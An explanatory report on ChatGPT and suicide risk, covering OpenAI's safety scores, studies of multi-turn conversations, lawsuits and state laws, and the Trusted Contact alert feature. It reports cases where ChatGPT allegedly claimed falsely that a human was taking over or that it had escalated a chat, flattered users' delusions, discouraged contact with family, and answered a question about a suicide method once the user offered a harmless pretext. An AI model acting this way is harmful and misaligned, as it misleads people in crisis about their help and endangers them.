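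In October 2025, OpenAI reported that automated graders gave an updated GPT-5 a score of 91% in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the August version. OpenAI also created a new set of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios chosen because models were likely to fail them, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. It did not say how long the conversations were. Because the 91% and 95% figures come from different tests, comparing them can't show that ChatGPT had become safer in long conversations than in short ones.

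In a sample of 630, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, which gives some independent support for the improvement. But experts who rated responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so any score of this kind has limited precision.

Scores from different OpenAI documents are also hard to compare. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that the score for self-harm instructions rose from 80.5% in the August version to 89.0% in the October one. In the GPT-5.1 system card, it gave 85.8% and 94.3% for what appear to be the same two versions. Both documents show a gain of 8.5 points, but taking the starting score from one and the final score from the other would give a gain of nearly 14 points or only about 3.

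On 14 May 2026, a week after launching Trusted Contact, OpenAI described its most direct response to the problem. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes safety summaries that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. It also trained ChatGPT to pay more attention to warning signs that build up within a single conversation.

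OpenAI reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long single conversations, and by 39% across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. It gave no baselines, so these percentages are hard to interpret. If OpenAI meant that the share of safe responses grew by half, that share could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, but it can't have started above 67%, or it would now exceed 100%. That would be a poor starting point for May 2026, even on tests that OpenAI designed to be hard. If OpenAI meant that failures fell by half, the starting point could have been almost anything.

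OpenAI rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves more attention because an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later chat.

### Independent tests

Most studies of how chatbots respond to suicide risk use a single prompt and a single reply, as *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* noted in a review of the field. Several research teams published tests of longer conversations in 2026, and their results differ.

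The largest study is about distress in general. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers in London. The researchers scripted an everyday conversation and added five small cues related to depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The user mentioned all five cues at turn 21 in one version, and one every five turns in the other, with the last at turn 21. Across more than 7,400 conversations, the researchers checked whether the reply at turn 21 was as strong as the support workers thought it should be.

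| Model | Met the standard with cues in one message | Met the standard with cues spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |

Both versions were 21 turns long, so length cannot explain the gap. The models did worse because they had to put the cues together. The support workers barely lowered their expectations when the cues were spread out. The drops were also much smaller for the two Claude models, which suggests that the weakness is not inherent in chatbots.

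Despite its 3% result, GPT-5.5 at least gently suggested support in 71% of the conversations with scattered cues, but the support workers usually wanted something firmer. Peart and colleagues scored only the last reply, so a suggestion at turn 11 did not count. They also tested the models through a developer interface, with reasoning switched off and without ChatGPT's own instructions, classifiers or memory. None of the cues amounted to a crisis. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT fails people who openly mention suicide, and is more relevant to people who never quite say it.

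*Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test of how the actual ChatGPT product responds to suicide risk, with more encouraging results. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao eight scripted scenarios in which the risk of suicide rose over five messages. They presented each scenario in three ways and recorded whether the chatbots urged suitable real-world help in time. The chatbots did so in 41.7% of cases when they saw each message alone and 87.5% when one prompt contained all the messages so far and an instruction to consider them together, but only 50.0% in a real back-and-forth conversation.

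The chatbots therefore had the information in the real conversations but often failed to use it. In 12 of 96 steps from one message to the next, their replies became less urgent as the danger grew. ChatGPT was an exception to the main result, doing better in real conversations than with the combined prompt by one scenario out of eight, while Doubao did far worse. Eight scenarios are too few to show that ChatGPT has solved the problem, and five messages is much shorter than the exchanges in the lawsuits. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than the one Adam used.

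Peart and colleagues summarise other research that comes closer to testing the effect of conversation length. Kalinich and colleagues inserted statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts, after up to 200 turns of real therapy transcripts, and found that models flagged the suicidal ones less reliably the later they appeared. Wei and colleagues ran 15-turn simulations in which users hinted at suicide through cultural references. GPT-4o mentioned the risk in 8.3% of its responses and GPT-5 in 41.7%. Judd and colleagues, by contrast, found that models were more likely to acknowledge suicide risk after several disclosures, which suggests that longer conversations can help when they add clearer evidence of risk. However, 14% of responses still encouraged the user to keep chatting.

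Tests with users who deliberately push for harmful answers show steeper declines. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three openly available models had high rates of safe answers on the first turn, but the rate fell to as low as 15% in longer conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers three-message conversations in which people say they intend to treat themselves medically. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later produced an unsafe one. Most of those failures came at the very next message, too early for conversation length to explain much. Some models returned to a safe answer by the third message. The users in these tests don't represent most people in despair well, but they resemble someone who rephrases a question after a refusal, as OpenAI says Adam did.

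The independent studies broadly support OpenAI's admission, but they suggest that length is only part of the problem, since scattered cues and simple persistence can defeat a safeguard within a few messages.

### How the Raines use the admission

Matthew and Maria Raine argue in their complaint that the admission proves OpenAI knew about a defect and hid it. They say the company either found the flaw in its hurried tests of GPT-4o and released the model anyway, or discovered it in the following months and kept selling the product without telling anyone. Elsewhere in the complaint, they call OpenAI's account of weakening safeguards "a distraction meant to conceal the real problem", which in their view was the removal of the rule that ChatGPT must refuse to engage on self-harm.

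The claim of concealment depends on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, before Adam died in April 2025, and the admission gives no dates. The phrase "learned over time" suggests that the company had known for a while, but does not indicate how long. The 73.5% score does not settle the matter either, because OpenAI published it in August 2025 using a test set that was new at the time. Internal test results from 2024 would be much stronger evidence.

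The Raines also exaggerate in places when describing the post. They write that OpenAI acknowledged there that people actually use ChatGPT in multi-turn conversations, but OpenAI had described short exchanges as "common". A better source for their point is the gpt-oss model card, where OpenAI called its "highly multi-turn" test conversations "more representative of production data". They also say that OpenAI admitted the flaw only after their lawsuit exposed its testing methods, but the post appeared on the day they sued, and the 73.5% figure had already been public for three weeks. Still, publishing that figure in a technical table did not warn ordinary users or parents, who would not see it there.

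Both arguments can be true, since ChatGPT could have had bad rules as well as safeguards that weakened, and the law does not require the Raines to name a single cause. The bad rules may even have contributed to the weakening, because if ChatGPT had refused to discuss suicide from the start, there might have been no long conversation about it in which the safeguards could weaken. The Raines come close to saying this when they allege that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to stay in the conversation even after its guardrails had deteriorated.

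Bad rules and degraded safeguards are much harder to combine as explanations of a particular reply, because ChatGPT would have been following its training in the first case and departing from it in the second. The Raines allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning "even in a first exchange", which the length of a conversation cannot explain. A harmful answer after weeks of hotline referrals fits OpenAI's account of degradation better. The full transcripts could help settle this, because harmful replies should cluster late in long chats if degradation was the main cause, and should also appear near the beginning if it was not.

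Calling degradation a distraction has another problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the training that teaches ChatGPT not to give self-harm instructions can weaken in a long conversation. A stricter refusal rule taught the same way might have weakened too. The rule would hold up better if a separate system enforced it.

### A check outside the model

If a model can fail late in a conversation, it makes sense not to rely on the model alone to detect when a user needs help. A separate detector does not have to keep the conversation going or please the user, and it has no earlier replies to stay consistent with. It can also trigger an action that the chatbot cannot talk the user out of.

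OpenAI took a step in this direction in September 2025, when it began testing the routing of sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch happens message by message and is temporary. The switch replaces the model that may have drifted, but only if the system detects that the conversation has become sensitive.

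A detector can fail at that point. OpenAI's classifiers have underestimated severity before, and the alleged 0% score for Adam's last image would be an extreme case. A detector that scores messages one at a time will miss scattered cues like those Peart and colleagues used. Reading the whole conversation should catch more of them, but the models that Kalinich and colleagues studied became worse at spotting suicidal statements as the transcript grew, and the detector may have the same problem. Safety summaries may help by reducing months of chats to a few facts, if the model writing them selects the relevant ones.

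Making the detector more sensitive also produces more false alarms. Liu and colleagues included conversations with people who were very distressed but not suicidal, and in the real back-and-forth format the chatbots wrongly identified a suicide risk in 11 of 60 replies. When only the user sees the response, such a mistake leads to an unnecessary hotline number. If the detector can alert a friend or relative, the same mistake reveals something private and may frighten someone for no reason. That is a good argument for having a person check the conversation first.

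## What other lawsuits and official actions did OpenAI face by May 2026?

By 7 May 2026, when OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, more than a dozen lawsuits had accused ChatGPT of harming its users or people near them, and most of the cases involved adults. In one, the parents of a 23-year-old asked a court to make OpenAI alert emergency contacts when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Officials were mainly worried about children. New York and California had passed laws on chatbots and suicide risk, but neither requires a company to tell a third person.

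### The suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, seven sets of plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Los Angeles and San Francisco. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which helped bring the suits, named four people who had died and three who had survived. Six of the seven were adults. The Center's founder, Matthew Bergman, said OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to entangle people emotionally "regardless of age, gender, or background".

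The lawyers' motion for coordination, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dates the harm in every case to April 2025 or later. OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory that month. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Allan Brooks, one of the survivors, OpenAI also admitted that an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic" (more inclined to flatter and agree). OpenAI said it had withdrawn the update, but Brooks alleges that this did not protect him.

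The shared timing is slightly at odds with another of the plaintiffs' arguments, that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests before its launch in May 2024. If a badly tested launch were the whole explanation, some of the harm should have appeared in the first eleven months. The dates fit the changes of April 2025 better, but they may just reflect which cases the lawyers chose to file first, since the lawyers said they were investigating dozens of other potential claims.

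The four bereaved families also plead negligence per se, which the Raines did not. They argue that the defendants broke a California statute that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide, and that breaking a law meant to protect people like the victims is enough to show a lack of care. Zane Shamblin's parents also allege manslaughter, and were the first plaintiffs to do so against OpenAI, according to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. These are still civil claims for damages and court orders. The families may have difficulty proving that the defendants acted deliberately, because they would have to connect text generated by a model to the intentions of a company or its chief executive.

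OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

### Promises of human help

Zane Shamblin had recently finished a master's degree in Texas when he died in July 2025, aged 23. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of his last chats, and excerpts from thousands more, for CNN's *You're not rushing. You're just ready*. In early July, after he wrote about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT told him it was letting a human take over, "someone trained to support you through moments like this". When he asked if it could really do that, ChatGPT said it couldn't, and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy".

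On his last night, Zane discussed his plans with ChatGPT for more than four hours before it again promised to hand him over to a person. It then gave him a crisis line number, the only one in that conversation. His parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT does not appear to offer any such handover. Zane had learned this three weeks earlier, so he probably did not expect anyone to come.

Karen Enneking is suing OpenAI over the death of her son Joshua, who was 26 and lived in Florida, in August 2025. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, he asked ChatGPT what it would take for its "human review" system to report a chat. ChatGPT answered that escalation to the authorities was rare and usually only for "imminent plans with specifics". On 3 August he told it that his preparations were complete and then, over several messages, how close he was to acting. He apparently expected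 someone to come, but nobody did.

His mother's lawyers allege that he relied on ChatGPT's answer. The Center says that he began sharing specifics because of it and waited hours for the help it had led him to expect. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* calls his messages "a clear cry for help". On the messages quoted so far, the lawyers' reading is more natural than the alternative, that he asked what triggers a report in order to avoid one, because someone with that aim would be unlikely to then supply the details ChatGPT had named.

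Tech Justice Law lists claims for wrongful death, aiding and encouraging suicide, product liability, negligence and unfair competition. It does not list misrepresentation, a claim to which reliance would normally be central. The exchange could still help show causation, because it gives a reason why Joshua spent his last hours typing to ChatGPT instead of calling someone.

Tech Justice Law also says there was no human review system. The review system that OpenAI described three weeks after Joshua died covered only threats to other people. ChatGPT's answer resembles that policy, so the model may have applied a rule about violence to a question about suicide. The answer gave Joshua a false idea of what would happen.

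Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old from Ontario, makes a related complaint. Over about three weeks in May 2025, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. When he realised that they hadn't, he asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI's safety staff. It said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later that his distress had set off an internal flag. His lawyers say it could not do what it claimed. Brooks then emailed OpenAI and got an automated message, though a support agent eventually wrote that his case showed "a critical failure in the safeguards".

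ChatGPT allegedly told three of the six adults in these suits that people would step in, when no one would. OpenAI could fix that cheaply by training ChatGPT to say that no one is coming and that the user should call for help. It could also make the promise true, but that would require staff, a way to reach someone, and a decision about how much to tell them. Trusted Contact partly does this for users who turn it on.

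### Relatives who had noticed

The suits also allege that ChatGPT turned users away from their families. Zane Shamblin's parents noticed in November 2024 that he had become withdrawn. By the following June he had stopped answering them, and his father asked the police to check on him. Zane phoned to apologise while the officers were there, and it was the last time they spoke. The next day he asked ChatGPT how quickly he should reply to his parents' texts. It allegedly answered, "You don't owe them immediacy." It also praised him for keeping his phone on "do not disturb".

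ChatGPT sometimes encouraged Zane to turn to other people. In January 2024, before GPT-4o, it praised his father's support and encouraged Zane to find a therapist. On 4 July 2025 it offered to help him write a short message to let his family know he was alive. A jury would have to decide whether ChatGPT caused his withdrawal, made it worse or mostly went along with it. By his parents' own account, he was struggling by late 2024, when they say his relationship with the chatbot changed.

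Joe Ceccanti, 48, lived in Oregon with his wife, Kate Fox, and used ChatGPT to plan a nature sanctuary. The Social Media Victims Law Center says ChatGPT began to reply as a being called "SEL" and to endorse his theories about time and reality. When he wrote that Fox thought it was brainwashing him, ChatGPT allegedly called his concern for her valid and said, "I'm here." He quit ChatGPT at Fox's urging, had a breakdown and was hospitalized. He later started using it again and stopped therapy. He died in August 2025. *ChatGPT’s Dark Side Encouraged Wave of Suicides, Grieving Families Say* reports that, according to Fox, he had no history of psychotic illness.

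The lawyers' summary does not mention Joe telling ChatGPT that he was suicidal. A system that looks for signs of self-harm might have found little in his chats, and an alert would have gone to his wife, who had already begged him to stop.

The three surviving plaintiffs allege similar interference. When Hannah Madden's family and friends sent the police to check on her, ChatGPT told her that she didn't have to let them in. It allegedly treated Jacob Irwin's conflicts with other people as proof that they could not understand how important he was. After Brooks's brother said Brooks seemed manic, ChatGPT told Brooks that he was neither manic nor delusional, and that his brother had not seen what Brooks had seen.

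In at least five of the six adult cases, someone close to the user had noticed that something was wrong but did not know about the chats. Zane's parents learned of his chats only two months after he died, when his roommate suggested looking. An alert could have told them that he was thinking about suicide, which they had not learned from a locked door and unanswered texts. But he would have had to choose them as contacts, either earlier or while he was avoiding their calls.

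Amaurie Lacey of Georgia, who died in June 2025 at 17, was the only minor among the seven. His father alleges that when Amaurie confided in ChatGPT, it presented itself as "just someone in your corner" and did not urge him to talk to his family. On the day he died, it allegedly hesitated over a question about a suicide method, then answered when he gave a harmless reason for asking, much as the Raines say it did with Adam. According to the Center's summary, no alert went out and no human heard about the exchange. Amaurie would have been too young for Trusted Contact, and the parental controls that might have covered him arrived almost four months after his death.

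### A demand for alerts to emergency contacts

The Shamblins asked the court for something close to Trusted Contact. According to Kuznia and colleagues, they want an injunction that would make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when self-harm or suicide comes up, require reports to emergency contacts when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and make OpenAI add safety disclosures to its marketing. Deseret News (2025) attributes the first two demands to other plaintiffs as well. But its article draws heavily on CNN's reporting, which mentions only the Shamblins, so it is safer to attribute the demands to them alone.

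The Shamblins demand mandatory reports whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, while Trusted Contact is opt-in and reserved for serious concerns. If each of the estimated 1.2 million weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent had a contact on file, the Shamblins' rule would produce well over a million alerts a week, plus more for users with vaguer suicidal thoughts. Many of those people might stop confiding in the chatbot. Some would then talk to a person instead, as the families want, but others might not talk to anyone.

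The two demands make more sense together, because a contact who already knows about the danger can take over when the chatbot stops.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams and other adult cases

On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had come to believe that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI in December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT accepted his delusions and built on them until they dominated his life.

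Soelberg's troubles began before ChatGPT was released. Police reports from 2018 onwards describe suicide threats and attempts. The best-known account of his chats, a Wall Street Journal article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, is based on interviews, 72 pages of police reports and nearly 23 hours of videos he had posted online. The newspaper did not have his complete chat log. The videos show ChatGPT agreeing with him, but he chose what to post and may have left out replies that challenged him.

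*AI Reporter* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Benesch, describes a second lawsuit over a man's delusions of brain implants and assassination plots, which ended in a murder-suicide. The victim's estate had filed the first, which also names Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and partner. The description fits the Adams case.

Trusted Contact would have been poorly suited to this case, because it deals with the danger users pose to themselves and the estate's complaint is about the danger Adams's son posed to her. Adams lived with her son and would have been an obvious choice of contact, but he thought she was trying to kill him.

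In January 2026 Stephanie Gray sued over the death of her 40-year-old son, Austin Gordon, who died the previous autumn after long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT. At least eight of the twelve suits that Judge Murphy brought together concern adults, including Gray's and First County Bank's. Two, the Raines' and the Laceys', concern minors. Excluding Soelberg, the twelve suits include the suicides of four adult and two teenage ChatGPT users.

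These numbers describe who sued and can't show whether adults are at greater risk than teenagers, because far more adults than minors presumably use ChatGPT and a few law firms selected most of the cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, rightly warns that the motion describing the cases is a partisan document. But even an unrepresentative set of cases was enough to show OpenAI that its legal exposure went well beyond children. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, made the spread of harm to adults its first lesson from the November suits.

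Another adult, Paul Hebert, sued OpenAI the day before the launch. Hebert, who founded the AI Recovery Collective, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications in 2025, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* (2026). His complaint closely fits the theme of missing human help, but he filed it too late to influence a feature that OpenAI had announced in February.

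### Congress, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general

Matthew Raine testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. He said ChatGPT had been "actively encouraging" his son "to isolate himself from friends and family", according to WKBW, a Buffalo television station. Two mothers who had sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, also testified. One was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. The other testified anonymously about her son, who was by then in residential treatment.

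The parents wanted Congress to act. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI pledged new safeguards for teenagers, including efforts to detect which users are under 18 (Fortune, 2025). The timing is good evidence that public pressure affected when OpenAI made its announcements, and perhaps what it announced, although the company had promised parental controls two weeks earlier. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had taken up the issue, introduced a bill that would bar minors from using AI companions. Neither the testimony nor the bill included a proposal for alerts about adults.

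The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry five days before the hearing. It ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers, and what they tell parents about the risks. The Commission used a power that lets it collect information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The order did not require OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

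State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI several times. On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 of them warned OpenAI and other AI companies that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. On 5 September the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI alone. They cited the suicide of a young Californian and the killing in Connecticut, and asked for details of OpenAI's safety precautions.

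Those two officials had more leverage than the rest because they could have opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure its business in court. They agreed in late October not to oppose it, after OpenAI accepted conditions that included a stronger role for its safety committee. The conditions concerned who inside the company makes decisions about safety and did not specify features of ChatGPT.

In December, dozens of attorneys general sent another, broader letter, telling OpenAI and other developers that flattering and delusional replies were endangering users, including adults. They asked for measures including independent audits and notices to people who had received harmful replies. Of the official actions, this letter best matches the adult lawsuits. However, the notices would have gone to the users themselves, who in cases like Joe Ceccanti's might have been the least likely to believe them.

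### What New York and California require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, the day before the seven suits were filed. California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October, took effect on 1 January 2026. Both laws cover chatbots that can sustain something like a relationship with a user, and they protect adults as well as minors.

| | New York | California |
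|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including a referral to crisis services | A published protocol to prevent content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, including a referral to crisis services |
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | At the start, and every three hours in long sessions | Where a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break |
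| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Alert to a third person | Not required | Not required |

From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This will give outsiders some data, though the counts won't show whether anyone followed up on the referrals.

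Lawyers could argue about whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot under California law, since people use it for work as well as companionship. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. OpenAI would find it hard to rely on that exemption given GPT-4o's memory and affectionate replies, as the plaintiffs describe them.

Both laws mainly require companies to refer users to crisis help, which ChatGPT was already trained to do. It gave Adam Raine dozens of referrals and gave Zane Shamblin a hotline number at the very end. A company could comply with both laws without alerting a user's family, so the laws put more pressure on OpenAI to make its crisis messages reliable than to contact anyone else.

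### Danger to other people

A separate group of cases accuses OpenAI of failing to warn the police or potential victims about users who were a threat to others. The Raines' failure-to-warn claims are instead about warnings to customers.

The worst case was a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which left eight people dead on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and some saw signs of real danger, but OpenAI's leaders decided the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister threatened to impose changes if the company did not make them. OpenAI then revised its rules on when to notify the police. Shortly before Trusted Contact launched,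 news outlets reported that families had sued OpenAI for not passing on a warning.

In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI over a man who had stalked her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that OpenAI deactivated his account after flagging it for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and that a human safety team restored it the next day. His chats allegedly named people he was targeting. She says OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. Unlike the families in the suicide cases, who say no human ever reviewed the chats, Doe says a human review took place and reached the wrong decision. How well human review works depends on the reviewers' judgement and instructions.

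Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation the same week, according to the technology site AIChief. It concerned an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University whose suspect had allegedly consulted ChatGPT. Daily Citizen, published by the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family, said Uthmeier seemed to want to know what data OpenAI collects, whether humans see it, and how the company reports crimes to the police. Florida did not sue until 1 June, after Trusted Contact had launched.

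OpenAI also faced pressure to keep conversations private. After it disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer threats against others to the police, many users objected angrily, as Al-Sibai described in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. A company pressed both to tell someone and to protect privacy has an obvious reason to prefer a recipient the user has chosen. That does not work for violence, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to nominate someone to be warned about it.

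### How directly each pressure points to Trusted Contact

The grades below depend on how closely a demand resembles an alert to someone the user knows, and on whether it covers adults. They do not measure how much each lawsuit or official action worried OpenAI, which could have feared a lawsuit with a low grade more than one with a high grade.

| Pressure | What it called for or alleged | Match |
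|---|---|---|
| Shamblin suit, November 2025 | Mandatory reports to emergency contacts | Strong |
| Enneking suit, November 2025 | Promised human help never came | Moderate |
| Ceccanti, Madden, Irwin and Brooks suits, November 2025 | ChatGPT came between users and their families | Moderate |
| Lacey suit, November 2025 | Nobody learned of a 17-year-old's danger | Weak for an adult feature |
| Attorneys general, August to December 2025 | Child safety, then audits and notices to users | Weak |
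| Federal Trade Commission and Senate, September 2025 | Information and protection for minors | Weak |
| New York and California laws | Referrals to crisis services | Weak |
| Adams, Doe and school-shooting suits; Florida's investigation | Protection of people a user might attack | Very weak |

The Enneking suit gets a lower grade than the Shamblins' because Joshua was allegedly waiting for the authorities, and alerting a friend is a different kind of help. The four suits about isolation describe a problem that contact with relatives might ease, but they concern delusions at least as much as suicide, and most of the relatives were already worried.

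The Shamblins' lawsuit is the strongest match for the feature, but they sued ten weeks after OpenAI had said it was considering letting ChatGPT reach out to a designated person. They cannot have given the company the idea, though they may have made it more urgent. The Tumbler Ridge shooting came only 17 days before OpenAI announced the feature, which suggests a link, but the outcry in Canada was about calling the police, and OpenAI responded by changing its rules for doing so.

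## How does Trusted Contact work, and where can it fail?

An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated monitoring later finds signs of a serious suicide risk, ChatGPT warns the user, trained staff review the conversation, and the contact may receive a short message asking them to check in. An alert helps only if every step works. Getting users to name a contact may be the weakest step, because NPR found little sign that OpenAI was telling users about the feature.

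### Naming a contact

To set up Trusted Contact, a user opens the settings, enters the contact's name and email address, ticks a consent box and saves the details. OpenAI also recommends adding a phone number, according to its help page *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. ChatGPT then sends the contact an invitation by email, text message, WhatsApp or its own app. Both people must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea, but the contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account.

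OpenAI suggests talking to the person first and offers sample wording, such as "Would you feel comfortable being that person for me?" This is good advice, since they could easily mistake an unexpected message about a friend's mental health for a scam. The conversation is also the hardest part of the set-up, because users have to tell someone that they might one day be in danger.

If the week passes without an answer, the feature stays off and ChatGPT prompts the user to choose someone else. If the person declines, the same user can never invite them again, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. A brother who declines because the message looks suspicious therefore can't get a second invitation, though he presumably could if he had ignored the first. OpenAI tells the user that the person can't take part at this time, but doesn't say why. That spares the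 contact some awkwardness, but a user who already feels unwanted may assume the person doesn't care about them.

Some adults can't enrol at all, or can enrol on only some of their accounts. The feature works in most countries but only on personal accounts, according to OpenAI's main help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. It excludes the Business, Enterprise and Edu versions, so a student who mostly chats through a university account isn't covered there. Each account can have one contact. Since 30 October, people have been able to stay signed in to two accounts in the mobile apps, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Each account has its own settings, so a contact named on one presumably doesn't apply to the other.

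Even correcting a phone number leaves the user temporarily without a Trusted Contact. The user has to remove the contact, add them again and wait for them to accept a new invitation.

### Detection and the warning

OpenAI's automated systems look for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern. OpenAI's launch post used the broader term "self-harm", but the company's help pages mention only suicide as a trigger for alerts. The narrower wording could exclude someone who injures themselves without wanting to die. OpenAI has not published its threshold for a serious concern or said how often its monitoring misses one.

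Trusted Contact will miss some people in danger, because OpenAI's classifiers have underestimated severity before, safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and some people only hint at the danger they are in.

When the monitoring flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact, encourages them to reach out to that person themselves, and suggests ways to begin. This happens before anyone at OpenAI has read the chat. OpenAI promises not to send a conversation to human review or notify the contact without first warning the user.

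The user therefore always sees a warning after a false alarm, even if the reviewers decide not to notify the contact. A novelist working on a bleak chapter, or a woman asking how to help a suicidal friend, might find the warning insulting and permanently remove their contact.

The warning also gives users a chance to hide their state if they want to. They can stop typing, say they were joking, or remove the contact in settings before a reviewer has looked. OpenAI does not explain whether removal cancels a review already under way. The contact gets a brief message saying the user has removed them, which might prompt a worried phone call, but only if they guess what it means. After seeing the warning, a user may also write more guardedly next time or move to another chatbot.

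OpenAI could avoid this by alerting contacts in secret, but users would find out the first time a friend called, and some would then stop confiding in ChatGPT. Warning users openly is the better choice for a feature that relies on people enrolling themselves. The warning may also help directly, because it arrives without waiting for a reviewer, and a user who half wants help can send one of the suggested messages straight away.

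### Human review and the hour's wait

OpenAI says that a "small team of specially trained people" reviews every notification before deciding whether to send it to the contact, and that it aims to do this in under an hour. It has not said what training the reviewers have, whether any are clinicians, or how often they reject a flag. The feature is available in most countries, so the reviewers have to judge despair, sarcasm and slang in many languages.

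The review has a target of under an hour, and the contact then has to see the message and act on it. Whether that is fast enough depends on how long the crisis lasts. Zane Shamblin discussed his plans with ChatGPT for more than four hours on his last night, so an alert within the hour could have reached somebody while he was still typing. Other crises are much shorter. For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing, Strauss and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of that attempt and making it. The patients were recalling a moment of extreme distress, and all had survived, so the figure may not hold for people who die. Still, a review that takes most of an hour can't help in a ten-minute crisis unless the user showed signs of danger earlier.

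Reviewers can also miss a real emergency or alert a contact when there isn't one. If they miss an emergency, the user has already read that their contact may be notified, and may wait for a call that never comes. OpenAI doesn't describe a second message telling the user what the reviewers decided. One would be easy to add, and Joshua Enneking's case is a strong argument for it, because he allegedly waited hours for help that ChatGPT had led him to expect.

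### The message and the person who gets it

The contact receives a brief notice by email, text message or WhatsApp, or in the app. OpenAI's sample says that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It asks the contact to reach out, links to advice, and warns that the system may have misread the conversation. It does not quote the chat.

Leaving the chat out of the alert protects the user's privacy and probably makes people more willing to enrol, but it also means the contact can't tell how urgent the danger is. They would get the same alert whether the user had described a plan to kill themselves that night or made an ambiguous remark about not wanting to wake up, so they have to guess whether to send a friendly text or drive over. OpenAI could add a rough urgency rating without revealing anything the user wrote, although the contact would then rely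 even more on the reviewers' judgement.

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* gives detailed and mostly sensible advice. It tells contacts to listen before trying to solve anything, to avoid guilt ("Think about how much it would hurt me"), and to ask plainly whether the person is thinking of suicide, because research shows that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. If they can't reach the person, they should try another way, consider asking someone else to check, and call emergency services if the danger seems immediate. OpenAI stresses that contacts are not responsible for keeping the person safe, though a parent who slept through an alert might find that hard to believe.

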